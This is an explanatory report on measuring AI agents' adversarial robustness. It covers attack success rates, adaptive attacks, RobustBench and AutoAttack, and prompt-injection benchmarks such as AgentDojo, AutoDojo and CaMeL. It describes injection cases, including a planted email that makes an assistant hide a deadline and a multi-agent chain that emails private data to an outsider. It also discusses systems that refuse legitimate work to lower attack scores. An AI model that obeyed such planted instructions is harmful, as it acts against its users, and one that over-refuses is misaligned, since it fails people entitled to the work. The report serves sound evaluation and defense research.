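# Can the adversarial robustness of AI agents be expressed as a single score without inviting gaming?

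## What a robustness score measures

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers long studied it mainly in image classifiers, which a small change to a picture can fool. They have since turned to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. While a fooled chatbot writes something it should not, a fooled agent may delete files or send private data to a stranger. People who build, buy and regulate agents would like a single number for how well an agent resists such attacks, but the first problem is deciding what that number should include.

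Suppose a user asks an email assistant whether anything in the inbox is urgent. Someone has sent a fake marketing email containing an instruction for the assistant to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this scenario from a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models.

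It is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in content that an agent reads to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and looks for an input that gets the model to do something its developer forbids, such as drafting a scam letter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks mostly concern content that harms the public, whereas injections harm particular users, for instance by leaking their data.

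How hard the assistant is to fool depends on what the sender of that email knows and can do. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants, can access and can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, argues that without a threat model a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In the competition, attackers controlled a fixed part of a single email, file or web page. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but each attack had to work within one turn of the agent. Real attackers usually know much less about their target, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That seems right for the attackers' knowledge but less so for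 their skill, because more skilled attackers, or the same ones with another month, might have found more successful attacks.

### Counting successes

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The score depends heavily on which of these the evaluator counts. After the organizers removed duplicates, the competition's participants had made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 attacks for a verdict, and succeeded 8,648 times. The same successes give an ASR of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission.

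Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model tested, succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios. Gemini was therefore 17 times as vulnerable as Claude when measured by attempts, but just under three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. The rate per attempt would be more useful to a buyer who expects occasional careless attacks than to one who expects a patient attacker. The second buyer would look at the share of scenarios, although that share grows with the number of people who try.

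A person, or more often a program, also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreak methods against three models and judged the answers in three ways. Translating harmful requests into less common languages succeeded for 96.0% of requests when the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, but for 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Of 50 answers the team examined, 31 only translated the request back into English.

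A judge can also make different kinds of mistakes on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge's mistakes lean towards false alarms on one system and towards missed successful attacks on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

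### Success at k attempts

Attackers need not stop after one refusal, so some evaluators report ASR at k attempts: the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. They also observed this effect when they put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, in plain words and with no jailbreak. When they made each request once, the stricter judge counted none of the answers as a success. After 100 tries per request, half of the requests had drawn at least one answer that the same judge counted,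 although some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic.

The formula holds only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than it predicts, while differences between scenarios make attackers do worse. Suppose two agents both fail in 1% of attempts on average. The first fails 1% of the time in every scenario, and the second always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest. After 90 attempts per scenario, attackers will have broken the first agent in about 60% of scenarios and the second in 1%. The success rate at one attempt therefore does not determine the rate at many, and rankings can change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that one attack method was behind another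 at a single attempt but ahead of it at 15.

Published comparisons sometimes mix values of k. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a method with 89% success appeared to beat a rival with 31%, but the first method had 392 attempts at each request and the second had only one. The notation is also ambiguous. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on chance in jailbreaking, counts a request as broken at k only if all k attempts succeed, so the rate falls as k grows. With p at 50% and five attempts, the success rate is 97% if at least one attempt must succeed and 3% if all must.

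### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

All these rates are averages over attacks someone chose to try. In a static test, the evaluator fixes the attacks in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defense or its responses and changes the attack accordingly. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%, where the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

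Part of the reason is mathematical. A threat model defines a set of permitted attacks, and testing a random sample of them gives a fair estimate of how well the average attack does. But a determined attacker wants the best attack for each scenario, and the best attack in a sample can never beat the best in the whole set. Further testing can therefore raise the figure for the worst case but cannot lower it. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker would search for that input rather than draw at random. A static test can thus give real evidence that a system is vulnerable, but only weak evidence that it is robust.

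The error bars that usually accompany benchmark results do not fix this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of language-model tests, derives them by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a large unseen population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy across the wider universe of similar ones. Both ideas suit chemistry questions, which stay the same whichever model is tested, but an adaptive attacker's next attempt depends on the system under attack. Using 10,000 old attacks instead of 1,000 shrinks the error bar by about two thirds, but it still describes only the uncertainty in the success rate of old attacks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, makes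 a similar separation by leaving both red-team testing (deliberate probing for weaknesses) and tests of agents out of its guide to good evaluation practice.

There is a case against judging every defense by the strongest attacker, because a buyer may reasonably care whether a casual amateur could break it or a team of specialists would need a week. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and tested whether each defense worked, not how hard it was to break.

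### Four ways to game a score

A developer games a robustness score by raising it without an equal gain in the agent's resistance to attack. Developers can do this in four main ways, several of which can happen without bad faith.

The most familiar way to game a score is to prepare for known attacks, often called tuning to the test. If the attacks in a test are public, a developer can train the model on them or write a filter that catches them. Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack in training and testing is likely to overstate robustness, even when that attack looked like the strongest available, because the defense may be fitted to that attack. One remedy is a held-out test, whose items the developer has not seen. NIST announced an evaluation program based on this principle in July 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.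 Secrecy keeps the test items out of training data, but it doesn't protect against attackers who adapt after the product is released.

A developer can also choose a favorable test suite, attacker or configuration. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rephrases the request led an attack built on nested fiction by 32 percentage points. The team then limited both attacks to five answers per request and cut the rephrasing attack from five parallel searches to one. The rephrasing attack then trailed by 50 points. The experiment covered only 50 requests, and because it changed two things at once, it cannot show which change caused the reversal. Still, a vendor advertising resistance to rephrasing attacks could truthfully quote either result.

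Refusing more legitimate work also lowers the score. An email assistant that declines to open any email has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Measuring utility, the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes with its defense switched on, exposes this problem. Carlini and colleagues asked for the equivalent in image classifiers, accuracy when nobody is attacking. For defenses that reject suspicious inputs, they also wanted a curve showing how much ordinary accuracy is lost at each level of strictness. If a developer publishes a success rate without a utility figure, readers can't tell whether the developer built a better defense or a system that refuses more legitimate work.

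Finally, the version that a developer submits for testing may differ from the one it sells. A success rate applies to a particular combination of model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, filters and sampling settings. A developer could submit a build with slow, strict checks and ship a faster one. It could also test the real product in good faith and update it a month later, which could mislead anyone relying on the old rate in much the same way.

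### Who wants one number

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, underlies all four. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* gives it in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A robustness score becomes a target as soon as sales, reputations or legal compliance depend on it, and there is demand for a score for all three purposes.

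Buyers want to compare products but can rarely run their own attack campaigns. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Laboratories want to compare a model with their previous release and with their rivals' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and the competition's main result is a chart with one success rate per model.

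The main European Union provision on robustness is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk AI systems. It applies to an agent only if the agent's use falls in that class. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must declare accuracy levels and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but they have no matching duty to declare a robustness metric. The article tells the Commission to encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for both accuracy and robustness. A later paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err but gives no metric for resistance to them.

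These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, now gives the deadlines as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

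## RobustBench: one number for image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers already have something close to the single score that buyers of agents want. RobustBench, a public leaderboard started by academics in 2020, ranks classifiers by the share of test images they still label correctly under attack. For years before that, researchers published scores that fell sharply when someone tried a better attack.

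In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Most later work has used the same narrow threat model, in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal weights, and may alter every pixel of an image, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Changes this small should not alter the correct label, so an attack counts as successful whenever the classifier's answer is wrong, and nobody has to judge the result.

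The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. A classifier f passes on an image x with correct label y only if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ that moves no value by more than 8/255

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing this share exactly is generally intractable. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the measured share is an upper bound on the true one.

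### Defenses that hid the gradient

Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in many small steps that increase the error, and brings it back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. A defense that makes the gradient unhelpful can stop PGD even though adversarial examples still exist.

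Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued, without proof, that their defenses withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some used operations with no usable gradient, while others added randomness or very long chains of computation. The team approximated the missing gradients, averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

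One of the broken defenses resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to attack the whole range of random choices, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defense recoded the brightness of each pixel as a row of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so the extra defense had made the classifier easier to fool.

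The 2018 paper also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, one of which is that an attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not catch every case, but other researchers came to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it is not sufficient, because some defenses obfuscate gradients without showing these signs.

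By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with an evaluation against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined how good those evaluations were. They picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and got around all of them. One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network to make the gradient useless. The accuracy of its best version fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Another tried to detect adversarial examples by checking how the classifier's scores shifted under random noise. Its detection rate fell from a reported 71.4% to zero.

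Most designers of these defenses had tried to attack their own work. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues beat all thirteen defenses with existing techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which, if true, makes a standard score difficult to produce.

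### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) nevertheless published an automatic test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They presented it as the minimum test for any new defense and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

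AutoAttack starts with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. In ordinary PGD, the evaluator chooses the step size, and a poor choice can make a weak classifier look strong. Auto-PGD begins with large steps to explore the permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the error or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.

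AutoAttack next runs Auto-PGD with a different measure of error. The usual measure, cross-entropy, becomes almost flat when a classifier is very confident, and the computer may round its gradient to zero. A designer can cause this just by multiplying all the classifier's scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein's replacement is a ratio. In its basic form, for an image that the classifier still labels correctly, it equals

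−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the highest, second-highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged. On one classifier, Auto-PGD left 79.7% of images correctly labeled with cross-entropy and 41.2% with a version of the new measure that aims at particular wrong labels.

The remaining two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging change within the limit. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can succeed where a defense has made gradients unreliable.

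Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance and used the same ones for all deterministic models, so designers can no longer pick settings that make their own defense look more robust than it is.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that required far more computation. AutoAttack also changed the models' ranking. A model trained with a method called bilateral adversarial training had a published robust accuracy of 58.6%, compared with 47.0% for the original form of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the newer method scored 29.4% and the original 44.0%.

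### The leaderboard and its rules

RobustBench launched in October 2020 with AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organizers, Croce and colleagues, partly accepted the objection that no fixed attack suits every defense, so they restricted which defenses could enter. They excluded classifiers that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization procedure each time they label an image. These features often defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust. The organizers acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded designs.

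Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the organizers test themselves. Developers who have not yet shared their model can post their own AutoAttack result, but the organizers mark it as unverified and may remove it.

For each model, the leaderboard gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Anyone may submit a stronger attack. AutoAttack raises a warning if Square Attack, which runs last, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. This automates the check for one of the 2018 warning signs. According to the RobustBench website, adaptive evaluations cannot be standardized "by definition", but they are mostly unnecessary for models that meet the leaderboard's entry rules.

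### Where the leaderboard stands in 2026

The original form of adversarial training, from 2018, scores 44.0% on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The best model of March 2021 reached 66.6%, and the best of 2023 reached 71.1%. In May 2026, Croce and colleagues' table of the project's downloadable models ranked a 2024 model by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.7%. The June 2026 paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also ranks it first. An ordinary classifier in the May table labels 94.8% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack.

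Progress seems to have stalled. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models on this leaderboard in July 2026, none published after 2024. The best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images, so the test is not saturated.

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much a defense reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust models label 93.65% of these images correctly on average, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so they make almost 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Some of this gap comes from differences in design. All 98 models trail the best ordinary classifier by 12.0 points on average, but they trail ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design by 7.6. Bunzel chose not to combine accuracy and robustness into one figure because the trade-off has two dimensions. The leaderboard shows both but ranks models by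 robustness.

### What the standard attack missed

A 2024 copy of the leaderboard, which Carlini used in a test for language models, lists 94 defended classifiers. Only two of them scored more than one percentage point lower under the best known attack than under AutoAttack. One, a k-Winners-Take-All model different from the one in the thirteen-defense study, fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The other, Stable Neural ODE, fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. That is a good record for an automatic test, though an entry can also keep its score because nobody has tried hard to break it.

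*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) suggests that the second explanation may be right in some cases. It introduced a program that searches for an attack suited to each defense, which is some evidence against the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The program clearly outperformed AutoAttack on ten of 24 defenses, finding between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples.

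The most instructive failures were near the top of the rankings. Stable Neural ODE and MeanSparse, a 2024 method, both add components to a classifier that others have already trained to be robust. Each addition appeared to help under AutoAttack, but later attacks, recorded on the current RobustBench pages and in the 2024 copy, lowered each modified classifier's score below that of the classifier it was built on.

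| Defense and dataset | Original classifier | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

The last row's figures come from RobustBench's separate leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The difference is small, but the pattern is the same. This pattern can also affect which model ranks first. Bunzel names another MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with an AutoAttack score of 75.3%, but the project's own table lists it second at 73.1%, presumably after a stronger attack.

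Researchers try many ideas and publish those that score well on the standard test, which favors defenses that happen to hinder the attack used in that test. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that existing attacks and their settings had been developed only against existing defenses. A test whose attack has not changed since 2020 will therefore tend to overestimate the robustness of some defenses from 2024. RobustBench's organizers limited this problem by letting a later attack's result replace a recorded score.

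### Changes outside the limit

Robust accuracy at 8/255 measures how well a classifier handles only one kind of change to an image. Croce and colleagues tested classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary classifier labeled 74.4% of them correctly, while three from the robust leaderboard labeled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the full set of artificial corruptions, but a buyer who needed a camera to work in fog would have done worse by choosing the classifier with higher robust accuracy.

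An attacker could also make large changes to a few pixels, or rotate the image. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against one kind of limit gives only partial protection against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the leaderboard's models under several kinds of limit and reports worst-case failures that testing under a single limit misses. The average also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that many robust models did much worse on deer than on other classes. They warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee that a model is safe to deploy.

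### Scores with a guarantee

Certified robustness approaches the problem from the other side. Instead of searching for a successful attack, researchers prove for as many images as they can that no permitted change alters the correct label. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

For some models the two bounds are close. The 2024 copy of the leaderboard includes a model with a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures. Proven accuracy is the only kind of score here that an adaptive attacker cannot reduce, provided the attack is of the permitted kind. In exchange, the model labels just 44.7% of unaltered images correctly. For classifiers that were not trained for certification, the provable figure is often far below the true one.

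Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in an influential 2019 paper, offers guarantees for larger networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image cannot overturn the vote. When the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy receives the winning label with probability p, the label is safe within a radius of

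R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99%, the radius is about 0.58.

This radius measures the total change to an image, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and moving each by the leaderboard's limit of 8/255 produces a total change of about 1.74. The guarantee in this example covers only about a third of that, or 2.7 levels per value. The system estimates p by running the classifier many times on each image, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Because the method is random, it falls outside RobustBench's entry rules, even though Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can yield valid certificates. Like any certificate, the guarantee covers only the changes that its threat model permits, so it does not extend to fog.

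### Why one number works here

A single number is useful here mainly because the threat model fixes what the attacker may change and what counts as success, so scores for different models can be compared. The same narrow limit on the attacker makes the score a poor guide to how well a model classifies foggy images.

The attacks also have to be strong without needing much computation. AutoAttack uses about as much computation as designers were already using for their own evaluations, and it usually comes close to the best known result. There is no equivalent standard for attacks on language models, partly because text does not change in the small, continuous steps that gradient methods need.

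Finally, the organizers and outside researchers need access to the models. The people who corrected the scores of Stable Neural ODE and MeanSparse could examine how the defenses worked and design attacks for them. If a vendor let outsiders only query its product, the same flaws could go unnoticed for much longer, leaving the inflated score uncorrected.

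## AgentDojo: how a fixed set of attacks wears out

RobustBench can use one standard test partly because its attacks adjust to each classifier. AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection against agents, came with fixed attacks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented the test as an environment that other researchers would keep extending with new tasks, attacks and defenses. Most developers of defenses reused the original attacks instead, and by 2026 the best known of those attacks had almost stopped working on some models, even without an added defense.

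### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. In each, the agent has tools to read and change data, for example by searching emails or sending money. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as a payment to the attacker's account. The test puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the bill.

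Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment. The first version had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks for the workspace, 21 and 5 for Slack, 20 and 7 for travel, and 16 and 9 for the bank, which gives

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

These cases contain only 27 attacker goals, so a defense that happens to block a single workspace goal gains 40 cases at once.

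After each run, short programs check whether the agent paid the bill and whether money reached the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo reports attack success separately from utility, which it measures with and without attacks. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the attacker's task. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A low attack success rate alongside low utility may therefore reflect incompetence rather than robustness.

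The strongest of the original attacks is a message that poses as the user and asks the agent to do something else first. Small changes in wording greatly affect how often it succeeds. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, one version succeeded in 45.8% of cases, but in only 23.7% when it addressed the agent as Claude. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that it is extremely easy to build a weak defense that stops any particular attack. They wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks", and made it simple to add new attacks.

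Even so, most developers have tested their defenses against the original hand-written attacks, according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). Scoring well against those attacks takes little effort. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a second language model between GPT-4o and its tools to remove suspicious content from the tools' output. The success rate of AgentDojo's main attack fell from 57.7% to zero, while benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. They recommended the defense but also concluded that simple methods easily saturate such benchmarks, meaning that most systems score near the best value and the test no longer separates them. They blamed mainly weak attacks, but also flawed measures and bugs.

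### The same model, with new attacks

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how much new attacks could change a result. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the institute's tests of an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then one of the most resistant on AgentDojo, and the strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

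CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace's user tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. The model was the same in both measurements, so the difference of 70 percentage points came from the attacks.

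AgentDojo normally makes one attempt per case. CAISI chose five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every case, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, so the agent must have been nearly immune in some cases and very vulnerable in others.

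CAISI recommended reporting each injection task separately, because a low success rate for stealing a user's files may matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email. Its staff also fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added new attacker goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address. The agent often complied with these too.

### When the attack fails without a defense

With a rate of 11%, a defense could still show some improvement. Ma and colleagues tested later models on 389 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking environments. With no added defense, AgentDojo's main attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases against GPT-4o-mini but in only one case (0.3%) against Claude Haiku 4.5.

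Any defense added to that Claude model will show an attack success rate near zero, because the rate was already that low without it. One of the ten defenses that Ma and colleagues tried puts a sentence before each tool's output, telling the agent not to follow instructions in it. With this reminder, the attack succeeded in 0% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 39.3% against GPT-4o-mini. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0%, but a buyer would learn almost nothing about the reminder from it. A filter called ProtectAI raised the rate on Claude to 2.8%, perhaps by deleting parts of the attack that made it easy to recognize.

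AutoDojo, the system that Ma and colleagues built, replaces the fixed attack with a search. It starts from existing attacks, ranked by how often they succeed. In each round, a language model reads the ranking, produces a diagnosis of why some attacks failed, and writes one new attack. AutoDojo tries the new attack on all the user tasks that lead the agent to read the same content, and adds the result to the ranking. The score of an attack x is a simple count:

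S(x) = number of those user tasks on which the agent carries out the attacker's goal

After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the new attack with the highest score. The attacking model receives only these counts and general knowledge about types of defense. It cannot access the agent's internals and is not given the identity of the defense that is running. It is therefore a much weaker attacker than those of Nasr and colleagues, who knew each of the twelve defenses they broke.

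The search still restored much of the success that some defenses had suppressed on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | Original attack, success | AutoDojo, success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
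| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI are filters that try to remove injected instructions before the agent reads them. PIGuard stopped the original attack completely. In one case where AutoDojo got past it, the attack looked like ordinary payment details in a bill, with no sentence that read like an order to the agent.

AutoDojo's success rate also depended on how much the user left the agent to decide. With PIGuard on, it was 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as the tasks on a to-do list. The second rate is uncertain because it comes from only 24 cases across four user tasks. Even so, a vendor who chose the mix of tasks could probably change the average a lot.

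AutoDojo's success rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. AutoDojo did worse than the original attack against undefended GPT-4o-mini because Ma and colleagues required a new attack even where an old one worked better. A real attacker would use the better one. More rounds also raised the success rate against PIGuard, from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

### Restricting what the agent can do

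The last four defenses in the table mainly limit the agent's actions, and AutoDojo gained much less against them. Its success against DRIFT more than doubled, which Ma and colleagues attribute to DRIFT's use of a language model to judge instructions while the agent runs. They found that CaMeL and ROPE protected best, though they designed ROPE themselves. Against CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, both kinds of attack succeeded in 0% to 1.8% of cases on all five models.

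CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program of the steps to take. The second reads outside content but cannot use tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to summarize meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. The first model plans the search, the summary and the email before either model has read the notes, so an instruction hidden in the notes cannot add another step.

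The hidden instruction could still corrupt a value the program uses, such as an address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against written policies and allows or blocks the call.

This is closer to the certificates for image classifiers than to a good test score, because one can explain why a whole class of attacks should fail. Like a certificate, it holds only under its own assumptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The coordinating agent included the database's contents in a request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to an outsider. The experiment left out the policies on individual tool calls, which might have blocked the email,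 but the planted instruction had still changed the third agent's plan.

On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent. A structural flaw would be hard to suspect from the 0.2% figure alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, which keeps untrusted data separate when agents pass it on, lowered the rate to 0.0%. The case for this remedy rests far more on its design than on the 0.2-point drop.

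CaMeL can greatly reduce utility, but measurements of the loss vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defense, reports no successful attacks on CaMeL in 629 cases, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 user tasks. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), utility fell only from 61.9% to 57.7% on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with an average attack success rate of 1.7%. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss tends to shrink as models become more capable. In Ma and colleagues' results, which fit that pattern less well, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of user tasks without CaMeL and 38.6% with it. Differences in models and setups may explain some of the variation.

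### More attacks, but not more protection

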